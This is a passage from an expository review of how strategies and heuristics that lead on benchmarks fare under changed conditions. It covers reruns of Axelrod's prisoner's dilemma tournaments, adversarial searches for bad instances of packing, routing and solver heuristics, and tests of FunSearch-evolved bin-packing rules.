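The 63% comes from single runs, in which luck often reverses a small lead. For the table, Knight and colleagues averaged each match over 250 repetitions, which removes most of the luck. The increase from 63% to 85% therefore does not mean that an extra entrant helps tit for tat. Knight and colleagues do not explain the recovery between three and four additions.

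Simple arithmetic accounts for much of tit for tat's apparent robustness in these figures. With four newcomers, 63 of the 67 programs are the original ones. In the reruns, tit for tat averaged 2.878 points per move and k42r 2.861. That gap of 0.017 adds up to about 1.1 over 63 opponents, so a single newcomer can put k42r ahead only if k42r scores about 1.1 points per move more against it than tit for tat does. That is a large difference in a game where mutual cooperation gives each player 3. With four newcomers, the difference must average about 0.27. As long as most of the opponents stay the same, their matches largely decide the ranking, so tit for tat's continued success is evidence about those opponents.

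The original field was unusually favourable to tit for tat. Its programs cooperated on 75% of moves, and only the bottom 14% of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Many entrants had read about tit for tat's first win and written programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. The field was also less varied than its size suggests. Axelrod found that programs' results against five of the entries explained 98% of the variation in their overall scores, and Knight and colleagues got 96% in their reruns. A win over such a field therefore amounts to far fewer than 63 independent successes. Knight concludes in *A new preprint*, his account of the work, that generalising from that tournament "is a mistake".

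### A larger field

Knight and colleagues also added the strategies from the 2012 tournament that included Extort-2. Tit for tat dropped to fourth. The new winner was a relative of Extort-2 that is generous instead of extortionate, and k42r came second.

Their largest tournament had 272 strategies, combining the original entries with the rest of the library. The best of the 1980 entries, k42r, came sixteenth, so tit for tat finished lower. Eleven of the fifteen strategies above k42r were learned policies. They generally cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones, whereas tit for tat never exploits weak opponents. Omega TFT, a handwritten variant of tit for tat that can break out of cycles of retaliation, came third.

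The learned policies had an advantage similar to tit for tat's in 1980. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained such policies against more than 170 known strategies, many of which were also in the 272-strategy field. The policies' high ranks show that training against a known field works well, but not how they would do against kinds of opponents missing from the library. The winner's lead over k42r, a program from 1980, was modest, at 2.80 points per move to 2.74.

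### What one mistake does

Axelrod's tournaments did not include noise, a small chance that a move comes out as the opposite of the one intended. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, Ann and Bob, are cooperating, and Ann defects by mistake. On the next move Bob copies her defection, while Ann copies his earlier cooperation. They keep swapping roles this way until another mistake interrupts the cycle. Each alternates between 5 points and 0, an average of 2.5 per move instead of the 3 they got when both cooperated.

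Only another mistake can end it. If the player who was about to defect cooperates instead, both return to cooperation. If the player who was about to cooperate defects instead, both will defect until there is a further mistake. Let e be the small probability that a given player errs on a given move. The pair then moves between three conditions:

- from mutual cooperation to alternation, with probability 2e per move;
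- from alternation to mutual cooperation with probability e, and to mutual defection with probability e;
- from mutual defection to alternation, with probability 2e.

In the long run, the pair must enter each condition as often as it leaves it. This requires alternation to be twice as common as either of the others, so each player's average is

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

When two tit for tat players sometimes make mistakes, their average score per move falls in the long run to that of two players who toss coins. Rarer mistakes slow the decline but do not change the long-run average. With a 1% error rate, the first mistake comes after about 50 moves, and the expected average is about 2.5 over 151 moves, the mean match length in the second tournament.

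When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with 1% noise, the average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%. Tit for tat finished behind k42r, which came tenth. The new winner cooperated on 61% of moves and tit for tat on 70%. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is somewhat unfair to the 1980 entrants, who would probably have written different programs if the rules had mentioned mistakes.

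Small changes to tit for tat help a good deal. Generous tit for tat forgives a defection one time in three under these payoffs, so when one of two such players defects by mistake, they retaliate twice on average before cooperation resumes. But a player who always defects can exploit this, averaging 2.33 points per round against it and about 1 against tit for tat.

Another simple rule, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3 and changes it after scoring 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect on the next move, and then both return to cooperation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) that the rule did unexpectedly well in simulated evolution. But against a player who always defects, it alternates between cooperation and defection and averages only 0.5 points per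 move.

### Can tit for tat hold a population?

Axelrod also argued that tit for tat could persist under natural selection, where strategies with higher scores leave more offspring. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, any other strategy does worse while it is rare. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argue in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no strategy with fixed, non-random rules meets this standard.

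García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, show how tit for tat can be displaced. In a population of tit-for-tat players, someone who always cooperates gets the same score as everyone else, so such players can become common by chance. Once there are enough of them, a player who always defects can invade.

The payoffs determine how many is enough. In matches of n moves, a defector gets 5n points from a constant cooperator and n + 4 from a tit-for-tat player. Everyone else gets 3n as long as defectors are rare. If a share x of the population always cooperates, the defector does better when

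5nx + (n + 4)(1 − x) > 3n.

For n = 200, x must exceed 49.7%. A few constant cooperators are therefore harmless, but tit for tat cannot keep their number down. García and van Veelen report that every equilibrium of the game has some such route out if the game is long enough, so populations should keep moving between cooperation and defection.

Bendor and Swistak (1995), in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, argue that Axelrod's claim and Boyd and Lorberbaum's are compatible, because stability has more than one meaning. In a weaker sense, a strategy is stable if no rare newcomer does better than it, and tit for tat can meet that standard in long games without noise.

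*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a later paper by Boyd, shows that a non-random strategy can be evolutionarily stable if errors are always possible. To be stable, it must be the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Tit for tat does not meet this condition. Suppose Ann and Bob both play tit for tat, and Bob retaliates after Ann defects by mistake. In a long match, Ann would do better to cooperate and return to 3 points per move than to copy Bob's defection and average 2.5.

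### What remains of Axelrod's advice

The broadest test of his advice covers 195 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library in 45,686 tournaments. For each trial, Glynatsi and colleagues drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random and ran four tournaments with them: one with a fixed number of moves, one with noise, one with a random ending, and one with both noise and a random ending. They measured success by a strategy's median rank, from 0 for first place to 1 for last. In an earlier analysis of the same data, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (2020), Glynatsi and Knight found that tit for tat's median rank was 0.34, about a third of the way down, in tournaments with fixed lengths and no noise.

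Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that no strategy does well in all four settings, though a learned policy that had trained with 5% noise comes close. It was among the best four in every setting when they capped both the noise and the chance of a match ending at 10% per move, and its median rank was never worse than 0.05. But it, too, was playing against strategies from the library on which it had trained.

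Being nice still helps when matches are long and moves are carried out as intended. In the tournaments without noise, strategies that kept cooperating after mutual cooperation tended to rank higher, and those that offered cooperation after mutual defection tended to rank lower. Retaliation still helps too, but the best amount depends on the setting. Glynatsi and colleagues recommend punishing defection readily in short matches and being more generous when there is noise.

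Their results contradict Axelrod's warnings against cleverness and envy. Complicated strategies took most of the top places in the tournaments without noise, and successful ones often exploited opponents who let them. They also find that winners usually cooperated about as often as the average participant. This may explain tit for tat's early success, because a player who copies its opponents cooperates about as much as they do.

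All of this evidence comes from programs playing one game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Game theory in biology*, a review of the field's first fifty years, notes that it is not obvious that real organisms typically face this game.

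## How do search heuristics that lead on benchmarks fail, and how can the failures be found?

Search heuristics usually fail because they make early choices that later lead to poor solutions. A benchmark may contain few instances where this matters, so a heuristic can lead it for years without anyone learning how badly it can do. Researchers find such failures by using computers to search for bad instances. They can also compare a heuristic's answers with proven bounds, which doesn't require a rival heuristic. A heuristic for packing or routing usually has no opponent, unlike the programs in Axelrod's tournaments, so its users also need to know whether the bad instances will ever occur.

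### How Best Fit wastes a bin

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time and cannot be moved once placed. Best Fit, a standard heuristic for this version, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it, and opens a new bin if none does.

Suppose the capacity is 6 and the items have sizes 3, 2, 2, 3 and 2, in that order.

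1. The 3 goes into a new bin.
2. The 2 joins it, for a total of 5.
3. The next 2 does not fit, so it goes into a second bin.
4. The other 3 joins it, again for a total of 5.
5. The last 2 fits in neither bin and needs a third.

Two bins would have been enough, one for both 3s and one for all three 2s. Best Fit mixed the sizes and left 1 unit of space in each of two bins, too little for any item.

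György Dósa and Jiří Sgall proved in 2014 that the bin-packing heuristic Best Fit has a worst-case ratio of 1.7. If a list of items can be packed into ten bins, Best Fit may use as many as 17. But on random lists with sizes spread evenly between zero and the bin's capacity, the share of space it wastes shrinks towards zero as the list gets longer. A benchmark made of such lists would make Best Fit look almost optimal.

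### Why the simplex method stays fast

The simplex method is usually fast, although its worst-case running time is exponential. It always finds the optimum of a linear program, but it uses a heuristic to choose its steps. The feasible solutions form a solid with flat sides, and one of its corners is optimal. The method moves from corner to neighbouring corner, improving the result each time. The classic heuristic increases the variable with the highest immediate rate of gain.

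This rule can take more steps than necessary because it doesn't account for how far each variable can increase. Suppose the aim is to maximise 2x + y, where x and y cannot be negative, x is at most 5, and 4x + y is at most 25. Starting from (0, 0), the rule increases x first, because each unit of x adds 2 and each unit of y adds 1. It moves to (5, 0), then to (5, 5) and finally to the optimum at (0, 25), with values of 10, 15 and 25. Increasing y first would have reached the optimum in one step.

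In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty showed how to extend this pattern to any number of variables. With n variables, their feasible region is a distorted cube with 2^n corners, and the method visits all of them. For 50 variables that takes about 10^15 steps, or 36 years at a million steps per second. But on practical problems, the number of steps is usually a small multiple of the number of constraints.

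Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, offered an explanation. They imagine an opponent who picks the worst possible instance x, after which chance adds a small random error to its numbers. The smoothed running time is the highest average that the opponent can force:

max over x of E[T(x + σg)],

where T is the running time, g is a set of normally distributed errors, σ is their size and E is the average over the errors. If σ is zero, this is the ordinary worst case. If σ is very large, the errors swamp the opponent's choice, and the result is an average over random instances. Spielman and Teng proved that for a version of the simplex method, the smoothed running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem and of 1/σ. Bach and Huiberts, in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025), improved the way the bound depends on σ to nearly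 the best possible.

Small random changes to any slow instance usually produce a fast one, so the slow instances are isolated. This is a better reason to trust the method on untested problems than its benchmark record alone. Someone whose data contain measurement errors can expect the method to stay fast even on a kind of problem that no benchmark includes.

The argument is weaker for data without such errors. In most practical linear programs, nearly all the coefficients are exactly zero. For example, a constraint on one flight's crew does not involve the crews of other flights. Adding random errors would turn the zeros into small non-zero numbers. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) proposes an alternative, "by-the-book" analysis, which also accounts for how real simplex software works.

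### Judging an answer without rivals

Suppose a heuristic finds a 102-kilometre tour of a set of cities, and someone proves that no tour of those cities is shorter than 100 kilometres. The heuristic's tour is then within 2% of the optimum, however many other heuristics have been tried and however long their tours were.

Such a bound usually comes from an easier version of the problem. In a tour, each city is connected to two others and each connection is shared by two cities, so the tour must be at least half as long as the sum of every city's two shortest connections. In bin packing, one bound is the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin, rounded up. The five items in the example have a total size of 12, so they need at least two bins, and a packing that uses two must be optimal. Someone who had only Best Fit's packing would know that it used at most one bin too many.

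This bound is sometimes too low to confirm that a packing is optimal. For example, four items of size 4 need four bins of capacity 6, because no two fit in one bin. Their total size gives a bound of only three.

Because each bound applies to a single instance, bounds are useful when the source of instances changes. If a heuristic does worse on the new instances, the gap between its answers and the bounds will widen. Weaker bounds can also widen the gap, but either way the user gets a warning. A record of wins over rivals gives no such warning, because all the methods compared may get worse together.

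The main drawback is that proving a good bound can take much longer than finding a good answer. In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) ran a simple local search, which improves a tour by exchanging pairs of connections, from 300 starting points on a travelling salesman problem with 20 cities. The search came within 1% of the shortest tour 262 times. But Concorde, the standard exact program, took about eight seconds to find the shortest tour and prove it optimal, compared with about 0.1 seconds for a typical benchmark instance with up to 300 cities.

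### Searching for bad instances

An adversarial search looks for the instance I that maximises

H(I)/OPT(I),

where H(I) is the heuristic's cost and OPT(I) the lowest possible cost. The simplest method is a loop:

1. Start with any instance and calculate the ratio.
2. Change the instance slightly, for example by altering the size of one item.
3. Run both the heuristic and an exact method on the new instance.
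4. Keep the new instance if its ratio is higher, and otherwise return to the old one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until time runs out.

The highest ratio found is a lower bound on the worst-case ratio. If the search finds only low ratios, higher ones may still exist, because the search stops making progress when no small change increases the ratio.

*Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) describes a more powerful approach, a system called MetaOpt that uses a mathematical description of the heuristic instead of only observing its results. MetaOpt translates the heuristic and the optimum into one set of equations and inequalities. An optimisation program then looks for the instance on which the heuristic's result is furthest from the optimum.

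Researchers applied MetaOpt to demand pinning, a heuristic that Microsoft uses to route data between its sites. Demand pinning sends every small demand along its shortest path and optimises only the routes of the large ones. Suppose site 1 must send 100 units to site 2, site 2 must send 100 to site 3, and site 1 must send 50 to site 3. The links from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 can each carry 100, and a longer detour from 1 to 3 can carry 50. If 50 counts as small, the heuristic sends that demand through site 2, which takes up half of each link. The network then carries only 150 units, although it could carry all 250 if the small demand took the detour.

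On a network with 197 nodes, MetaOpt found demands for which the traffic carried by the heuristic fell short of the optimum by 33.9% of the network's total capacity. The gap was 20.8% for POP, a heuristic that splits the demands into random groups and optimises each group separately with an equal share of the capacity. Across the comparisons, MetaOpt found gaps 1.7 to 17 times as large as the best found by random search, hill climbing (the loop above) or simulated annealing, which is hill climbing that sometimes accepts a worse instance to avoid getting stuck. An engineer who had tested these heuristics only with random demands would have badly underestimated the possible losses.

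### Bad instances that people can understand

A computer search often returns a list of numbers with no visible pattern, so nobody can extend it to larger problems. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) avoid this by searching for short programs that generate instances. They use FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs. The same method has also produced packing heuristics. People then simplify the best programs and try to prove results about the instances.

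One of their targets was Best Fit with items in random order. An opponent chooses the sizes and chance decides the order, much as chance disturbs the opponent's instance in smoothed analysis. The best lower bound on the ratio had been 1.3. FunSearch found a list of 14 items, with many repeated sizes, that gave a ratio of about 1.497. The researchers reduced it to a pattern with two sizes. For any whole number m, the bins have a capacity of m(m + 1), and the list contains m items of size m + 1 and m + 1 items of size m.

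The example at the start of this section is the case m = 2. Two bins are always enough, if each holds items of only one size. Best Fit achieves this only when the first m items to arrive all have the same size. Otherwise it mixes the two sizes in one bin, which it can then never fill exactly, and it needs a third bin. Counting the possible orders gives its average result:

| m | Capacity | Items | Orders in which Best Fit needs only two bins | Average bins used, divided by two |
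|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | two 3s, three 2s | 4 of 10 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 12 | three 4s, four 3s | 5 of 35 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 42 | six 7s, seven 6s | 8 of 1,716 | 1.498 |

As m grows, the ratio approaches 1.5. The upper bound of 1.7 holds for every order, and therefore for the average, so the ratio for random order lies between 1.5 and 1.7. Best Fit does badly on these lists in nearly every order, so shuffling the items does not protect it the way small errors protect the simplex method.

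Nikoleit and colleagues improved three other bounds:

- The Nemhauser–Ullmann method for the knapsack problem considers items one at a time and keeps a list of the best trade-offs between weight and profit. In earlier examples, the list was never more than about twice as long along the way as at the end. The new examples show that this ratio can grow faster than any fixed power of the number of items, so the method can be very slow even when the final list is short.
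- In hierarchical clustering, each grouping of the data must come from merging two groups in the one before. For a standard measure of cost called k-median, nobody had proved that this requirement costs anything. The new bound shows that it can make the result at least 1.618 times as expensive.
- The gasoline problem asks how to place fuel cans around a circular route so that a car can manage with the smallest possible tank. Researchers had conjectured that one rounding heuristic never needs more than twice the optimum, even in a version with several kinds of fuel. The search led to an instance with a ratio of 4.65.

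The approach does not always work. It failed to produce a useful bound for k-means, a close relative of k-median.

### When an exact program fails

Exact programs always give the right answer if they finish, so they fail by taking too long. Fravel and colleagues searched for instances that maximise running time, so their results concern speed, not the quality of answers. Their search encodes an instance as a list of numbers, measures how long the program takes to solve it, and lets a general-purpose optimiser adjust the numbers, all without needing to know how the program works.

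They tried this on four problems. In flow-shop scheduling, jobs pass through a series of machines in a fixed order, and the aim is to finish as early as possible. SAT asks whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a logical formula. The third problem was the travelling salesman problem. The fourth, Hamiltonian cycle, asks whether a network contains a round trip that visits every point exactly once. For each problem, they compared the hardest instance they evolved with the hardest of at least as many random instances as a single search had tried:

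| Problem | Hardest random instance | Hardest evolved instance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow shop, 10 jobs on 5 machines | 4.5 s | 238.6 s | 53 |
| SAT, 200 variables | 0.47 s | 12.0 s | 26 |
| Travelling salesman, 20 cities | 0.79 s | 7.99 s | 10 |
| Hamiltonian cycle, 20 points | 0.28 s | 0.48 s | 1.8 |

Concorde, the solver used for the last two problems, makes some random choices, so its running time depends on a random seed. The table shows its times on seeds that the search had not used. On the seeds used in the search, the ratio for Hamiltonian cycle was 3.2. Another evolved travelling salesman instance took 9.97 seconds on the search's seeds but 1.31 seconds on new ones. The search had partly selected instances that happened to be slow on its seeds. Picking the best of many heuristics has the same problem, because it partly selects for luck.

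None of the 100,000 random flow-shop instances took longer than 4.5 seconds, so by the rule of three, at most about 0.003% of such instances do. But the random tests did not show how slow those exceptions could be. Even if 0.003% of instances took 238.6 seconds, they would add only 0.007 seconds to the average time, while a typical random instance takes 0.13 seconds. Someone who cares about the average can therefore ignore them, but they matter to a factory that needs a proven schedule within a minute if its own instances might resemble the evolved one.

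An instance that is hard for one program may be easy for another. A small flow-shop instance that took Google's CP-SAT 18.2 seconds took IBM's CP Optimizer 0.33 seconds. But the large instance in the table, which Fravel and colleagues evolved to be hard for CP Optimizer, was also hard for CP-SAT. CP-SAT found a schedule but could not prove it optimal within ten minutes.

One proposal is that papers on new algorithms should routinely report the hardest instance that a search with a fixed budget can find. This would make it harder to hide a weakness behind a favourable benchmark. The recommended procedure takes a few hundred to a few thousand hours of processor time per problem, which many but not all research groups can provide.

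### Would these instances ever occur?

Complexity theory guarantees that failures exist, but not that anyone will meet them in practice, which is the usual objection to adversarial instances. Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012), in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, explain the guarantee for NP-hard problems, a large class that includes SAT and for which most researchers believe no fast exact algorithm exists. If a fast heuristic for such a problem were wrong on at most n³ of the 2^n possible inputs of length n, for every n, then a fast exact algorithm would also exist. The same holds for any other fixed power of n.

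Failures can still be extremely rare. For some NP-hard problems there are fast heuristics that are wrong on at most 2^√n inputs of length n. At n = 400, that is about a million inputs out of 10^120. Hemaspaandra and Williams also point out that SAT programs perform badly on many random formulas but solve huge formulas from industry, including some that engineers used to check parts of an Intel processor. They suggest that industrial formulas are easier because people design complex systems from repeated parts.

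One reply to the objection is to restrict the search to plausible instances. Real network traffic mostly flows between a few pairs of nearby nodes. When Namyar and colleagues required all large demands to be between nearby nodes, the worst case for demand pinning had traffic between only 12% of node pairs, down from 54%, but the gap only fell from 33.9% to 33.4%. The heuristic's weakness therefore doesn't depend on wildly unrealistic traffic. This doesn't show that the traffic that exposes the weakness is common, because they imposed only a general pattern and the search chose the rest.

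Restricting the inputs can also remove the worst cases. First Fit Decreasing sorts the items from largest to smallest and puts each into the first bin with room. When six bins are enough, it may use eight. MetaOpt found such a case when it was allowed up to 20 items with sizes in multiples of 1% of a bin's capacity. With sizes in multiples of 5%, or with at most 14 items, the worst case it found used seven bins. A firm that packs short lists of items in standard sizes may therefore waste fewer bins in the worst case than the general bound suggests.

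Another reply is to look for whole regions of bad instances. First Fit, which works like First Fit Decreasing but takes the items in the order they arrive, packs items of 1, 49, 51 and 51 into three bins of capacity 100, although two would be enough. Best Fit also uses three. The example looks contrived because the two-bin packing requires the 49 and one 51 to fill a bin exactly. If the 49 were a 50, every packing would need at least three bins, so both heuristics' results would be optimal.

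But the example belongs to a much larger region. If the sizes are a, b, c and d in order of arrival, both heuristics waste a bin whenever

a + c ≤ 100, b + d ≤ 100, c + d > 100, a + b + c > 100 and a + b + d > 100.

The sizes 20, 35, 55 and 60 satisfy all five conditions. They still do if each size changes by up to 2.5 in either direction, so the failure does not depend on an exact fit and would remain despite small errors in the data.

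In *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain*, Karimi, Pirelli and colleagues (2024) try to find such regions automatically. XPlain starts from one bad instance found by MetaOpt, samples the instances around it, and expands the region in directions where many samples are also bad. It then uses a decision tree to describe the region with simple inequalities and tests whether the heuristic does worse inside it than just outside. Finally, it excludes the region and runs MetaOpt again, repeating the process until MetaOpt finds no more bad instances.

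To explain a region, XPlain compares the heuristic's decisions with the optimal ones on 3,000 samples. In the demand-pinning example, it highlights the shortest path, which the heuristic uses for small demands, and the detour, which the optimal solution uses instead. Karimi and colleagues also want the system to draw general conclusions, such as that demand pinning does worse when shortest paths are longer, but have only proposed this part. They expect the comparisons to become hard to read on large problems.

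XPlain's statistical tests clearly showed, for both routing and packing, that the heuristic does worse inside a region than around it. They don't show whether future instances will fall there. A user can estimate how often they will by counting how many past instances satisfy the region's inequalities, and then weigh the harm from the failures against the heuristic's usual advantage. The estimate can be wrong if somebody benefits from causing the failures. For example, opponents trained to defeat strong Go programs steer games into positions that those programs handle badly.

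### Finding out why a heuristic fails

Hooker complained in 1995 that competitive testing shows which algorithm is faster but not why. It also requires polished code, which takes time that researchers could spend on experiments. He thought his field had confused research with development, and recommended controlled experiments like those in other empirical sciences, where researchers change one factor and observe the effect.

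Namyar and colleagues noticed that demand pinning, a heuristic that routes small demands along their shortest paths, did much worse on some networks than on others of similar size. To find out why, they built artificial networks, arranging nodes in a ring and connecting each to a varying number of its nearest neighbours. With fewer connections, the shortest paths were longer and the gap between the heuristic and the optimum was larger. A small demand on a long path takes up capacity on many links, and other demands could have used that capacity.

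This explanation led to a repair that a ranking of routing heuristics would not have revealed. The modified heuristic sends a small demand along its shortest path only if the path has few links, and optimises the rest. With a limit of four links, the largest gap that MetaOpt could find was 12.5 times smaller. The modified heuristic saves less time, because it has to optimise more demands. It may also have other weaknesses, since the new gap is only the worst that the search found.

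### Choosing a heuristic for each instance

If different heuristics fail on different instances, the best response may be to use several. In 1976 John Rice called the task of choosing among them the algorithm selection problem. A selector measures features of an instance, predicts from them how well each algorithm would do, and runs the one it predicts will do best. The packing firm would be doing this if it recognised orders of kind C and used H2 for them.

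SAT shows how large the benefit can be. Fravel and colleagues measured the running times of several programs on different kinds of formula, stopping each run after 60 seconds:

| Formula | MiniSat | CaDiCaL with symmetry breaking | CryptoMiniSat | march |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeonhole | over 60 s | 0.009 s | over 60 s | 59.6 s |
| Tseitin | over 60 s | 0.008 s | 0.80 s | over 60 s |
| Evolved | 12.0 s | 17.8 s | over 60 s | 0.63 s |

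The pigeonhole formula states that 12 pigeons fit into 11 holes with no more than one in each. Symmetry breaking makes this easy to refute because the pigeons are interchangeable. The Tseitin formula contains a contradiction about odd and even numbers. The evolved formula comes from the search, which aimed to slow the first three programs but not march. Every program takes at least 17.8 seconds on at least one of these formulas, while a selector that always picked the fastest program would need at most 0.63 seconds per formula, plus the time to choose.

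SATzilla, a selector developed by Lin Xu and colleagues, won several medals at the 2007 SAT Competition. It predicted each program's running time from features such as the number of clauses per variable. By 2012, according to Hemaspaandra and Williams, the best SAT solvers were portfolios of this kind. A program with a poor average score can still be worth adding to such a portfolio if it is fast where the others are slow, so a ranking by average score would hide its value.

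Kate Smith-Miles and colleagues developed instance space analysis to show where each algorithm wins. They measure the features of many test instances, plot the instances on a map with similar ones close together, and colour each point by the algorithm that performed best. Empty areas show which kinds of instance the benchmark lacks, and researchers can then generate instances to fill them. If a heuristic's wins are all in one corner of the map, they cover a much narrower range of instances than their number suggests.

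Selectors and maps depend on measuring the right features. The lists 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 3, 2, 2, 3, 2 contain the same items in a different order, but Best Fit needs two bins for the first and three for the second. A map based only on item sizes would put both lists at the same point, so no selector could use that map to predict which of the two Best Fit will fail on.

Combining heuristics also helps less when one instance can make them all fail. Namyar and colleagues tested a method that runs both demand pinning and POP and keeps the better result. They expected a large improvement because the two heuristics seemed to fail for different reasons. Demand pinning does badly on small demands between distant nodes, and POP on large demands that share a link and land in the same random group. But MetaOpt found traffic that contained both patterns, and the combination reduced the worst gap by only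 6%.

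## Do heuristics evolved by language models keep their lead on new problems?

Heuristics evolved by language models usually keep their lead on new instances from their training distribution, even much larger ones. They often lose it when the distribution changes. The best-studied case is online bin packing. Several evolved heuristics clearly beat Best Fit on the kinds of lists used to develop them, but Best Fit performed best on a broad collection of other lists. Newer training methods have made evolved packing heuristics less fragile, though so far their average lead over Best Fit is small.

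### How FunSearch evolves a heuristic

FunSearch, the method that found bad instances for Best Fit, has also produced heuristics meant to replace Best Fit. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) began with a short program that puts each arriving item into the bin with the highest score. Fuller bins initially get higher scores, so the program starts out identical to Best Fit. The search changes only the function that calculates the scores.

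1. Pick two earlier scoring functions from a database, favouring short ones with good results.
2. Show both to a language model, the worse one first, and ask it for the next version.
3. Run the new function on the training instances and count the bins it uses.
4. Discard it if it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid packing. Otherwise, store it with its result.
5. Repeat about a million times.

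FunSearch keeps ten separate populations of functions in its database. Every four hours, it deletes the five worst and restarts each from the best function of a surviving population. This keeps the search from spending all its time on variations of a single idea.

The language model doesn't need to understand packing, because step 3 filters out its bad suggestions. But that filter uses only the training instances, so the scoring function can end up relying on any peculiarity of those instances that helps save bins.

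### Large gains on two distributions

Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved one heuristic for each of two kinds of list. In the first kind, the bins have a capacity of 150 and the item sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. They used 20 such lists of 120 items to evolve the first heuristic. In the second kind, the capacity is 100 and the sizes follow a Weibull distribution, here a roughly bell-shaped curve with an average of about 40. They used five of these lists, each with 5,000 items, to evolve the second. Later researchers call these heuristics FS1 and FSW.

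The table shows how many more bins each method used than a proven lower bound.

| Sizes | Lists tested | Items per list | First Fit | Best Fit | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20 | 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Uniform | 20 | 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| Uniform | 20 | 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| Uniform | 20 | 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull | 5 | 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
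| Weibull | 5 | 10,000 | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull | 1 | 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The gains are small on short lists. A list of 120 items needs about 48 bins, so FS1 saved roughly one bin for every four lists. For the list of 100,000 items, the lower bound is about 40,000 bins. Best Fit used about 1,500 more than that and FSW only about 12 more, which puts FSW within 0.03% of the optimum.

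The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports ten separate runs on Weibull lists, and all ten produced a heuristic that beat Best Fit, so the improvement did not depend on one lucky search. The heuristics' average excess on lists of 10,000 items was 0.44%.

But the 91 test lists all came from the two training distributions, and only the number of items changed. The competing rules were also weak, because First Fit and Best Fit are general-purpose and use no information about the sizes still to come, while FunSearch could adapt its heuristics to a known distribution. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, found no earlier research on online packing with either distribution, so there seems to have been no published specialised rule for FunSearch to beat.

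### What the evolved code does

FS1 is a list of conditions that score each bin by the gap an item would leave in it. Gaps of up to 7 units score between 1 and 4, with higher scores for smaller gaps. Gaps from 8 to 21 score between 0.90 and 0.98, and all larger gaps score 0.99. An item therefore goes into a bin that it would fill to within 7 units, if there is one. Otherwise it goes into the first bin that would still have at least 22 units left. On the training lists, an empty bin always meets that condition, so FS1 never leaves a gap of 8 to 21.

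Suppose an item of size 35 arrives and the fullest bin with room for it has 50 units left. Best Fit uses that bin and leaves a gap of 15, which is wasted because no item is smaller than 20. FS1 puts the item elsewhere and keeps the 50 units free for an item of 43 to 50, which would nearly fill the bin, or one of 20 to 28, which would leave room for a second item.

Herrmann and Pallez trace both thresholds, 7 and 21, to the minimum item size of 20. With other sizes, the same thresholds can make packing worse. If every item has size 10, Best Fit packs 15 items into each bin. FS1 stops at 12 because a thirteenth would leave a gap of 20, so it needs 25% more bins. Training did not penalize this because none of the training lists contained an item of size 10.

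FS1's performance also depends on the length of the list. It keeps space open for items that may arrive later, but when the list is short, many of those items never arrive. Herrmann and Pallez found that Best Fit was better on average for lists of fewer than 90 items, even with the item sizes FS1 was designed for.

FSW is much harder to understand. Its last step subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list, for no obvious reason. Herrmann and Pallez had to compare its decisions with those of other heuristics, item by item, to find out what it does. Roughly, it puts the item in a bin that the item would fill exactly, if there is one. Otherwise it picks the emptiest bin already in use if more than about 20 units would remain, and opens a new bin if not. The number 20 doesn't appear in the code, but it makes sense for the training lists, because only about 8% of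 items from that Weibull distribution are smaller than 20.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues presented readable programs as an advantage of their method. This holds for FS1, whose weakness with small items is visible in the code, but reading FSW's code helped little.

Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a simpler rule with two thresholds, a and b. It puts an item into the best-fitting bin if that would leave a gap of at most a. Failing that, it uses a bin where the gap would be at least b, and if there is none, it opens a new bin. With thresholds tuned to each distribution, the rule used on average 0.7% fewer bins than FS1 on uniform lists and 0.1% fewer than FSW on Weibull lists. FS1 was therefore not optimal even for its own training distribution. The better rule had been missing from the pool, like the packing firm's H3. Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing in advance that Best Fit could be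 beaten may have helped them.

### Ten heuristics on twelve data sets

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) ran the broadest test of evolved packing heuristics in *Beyond the Hype*. They tested five evolved and five handwritten heuristics on 6,064 lists from 12 data sets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. Many of the data sets came from research on packing with all items known in advance, and listed the items in an order that revealed an optimal packing, so the researchers shuffled the items in those lists.

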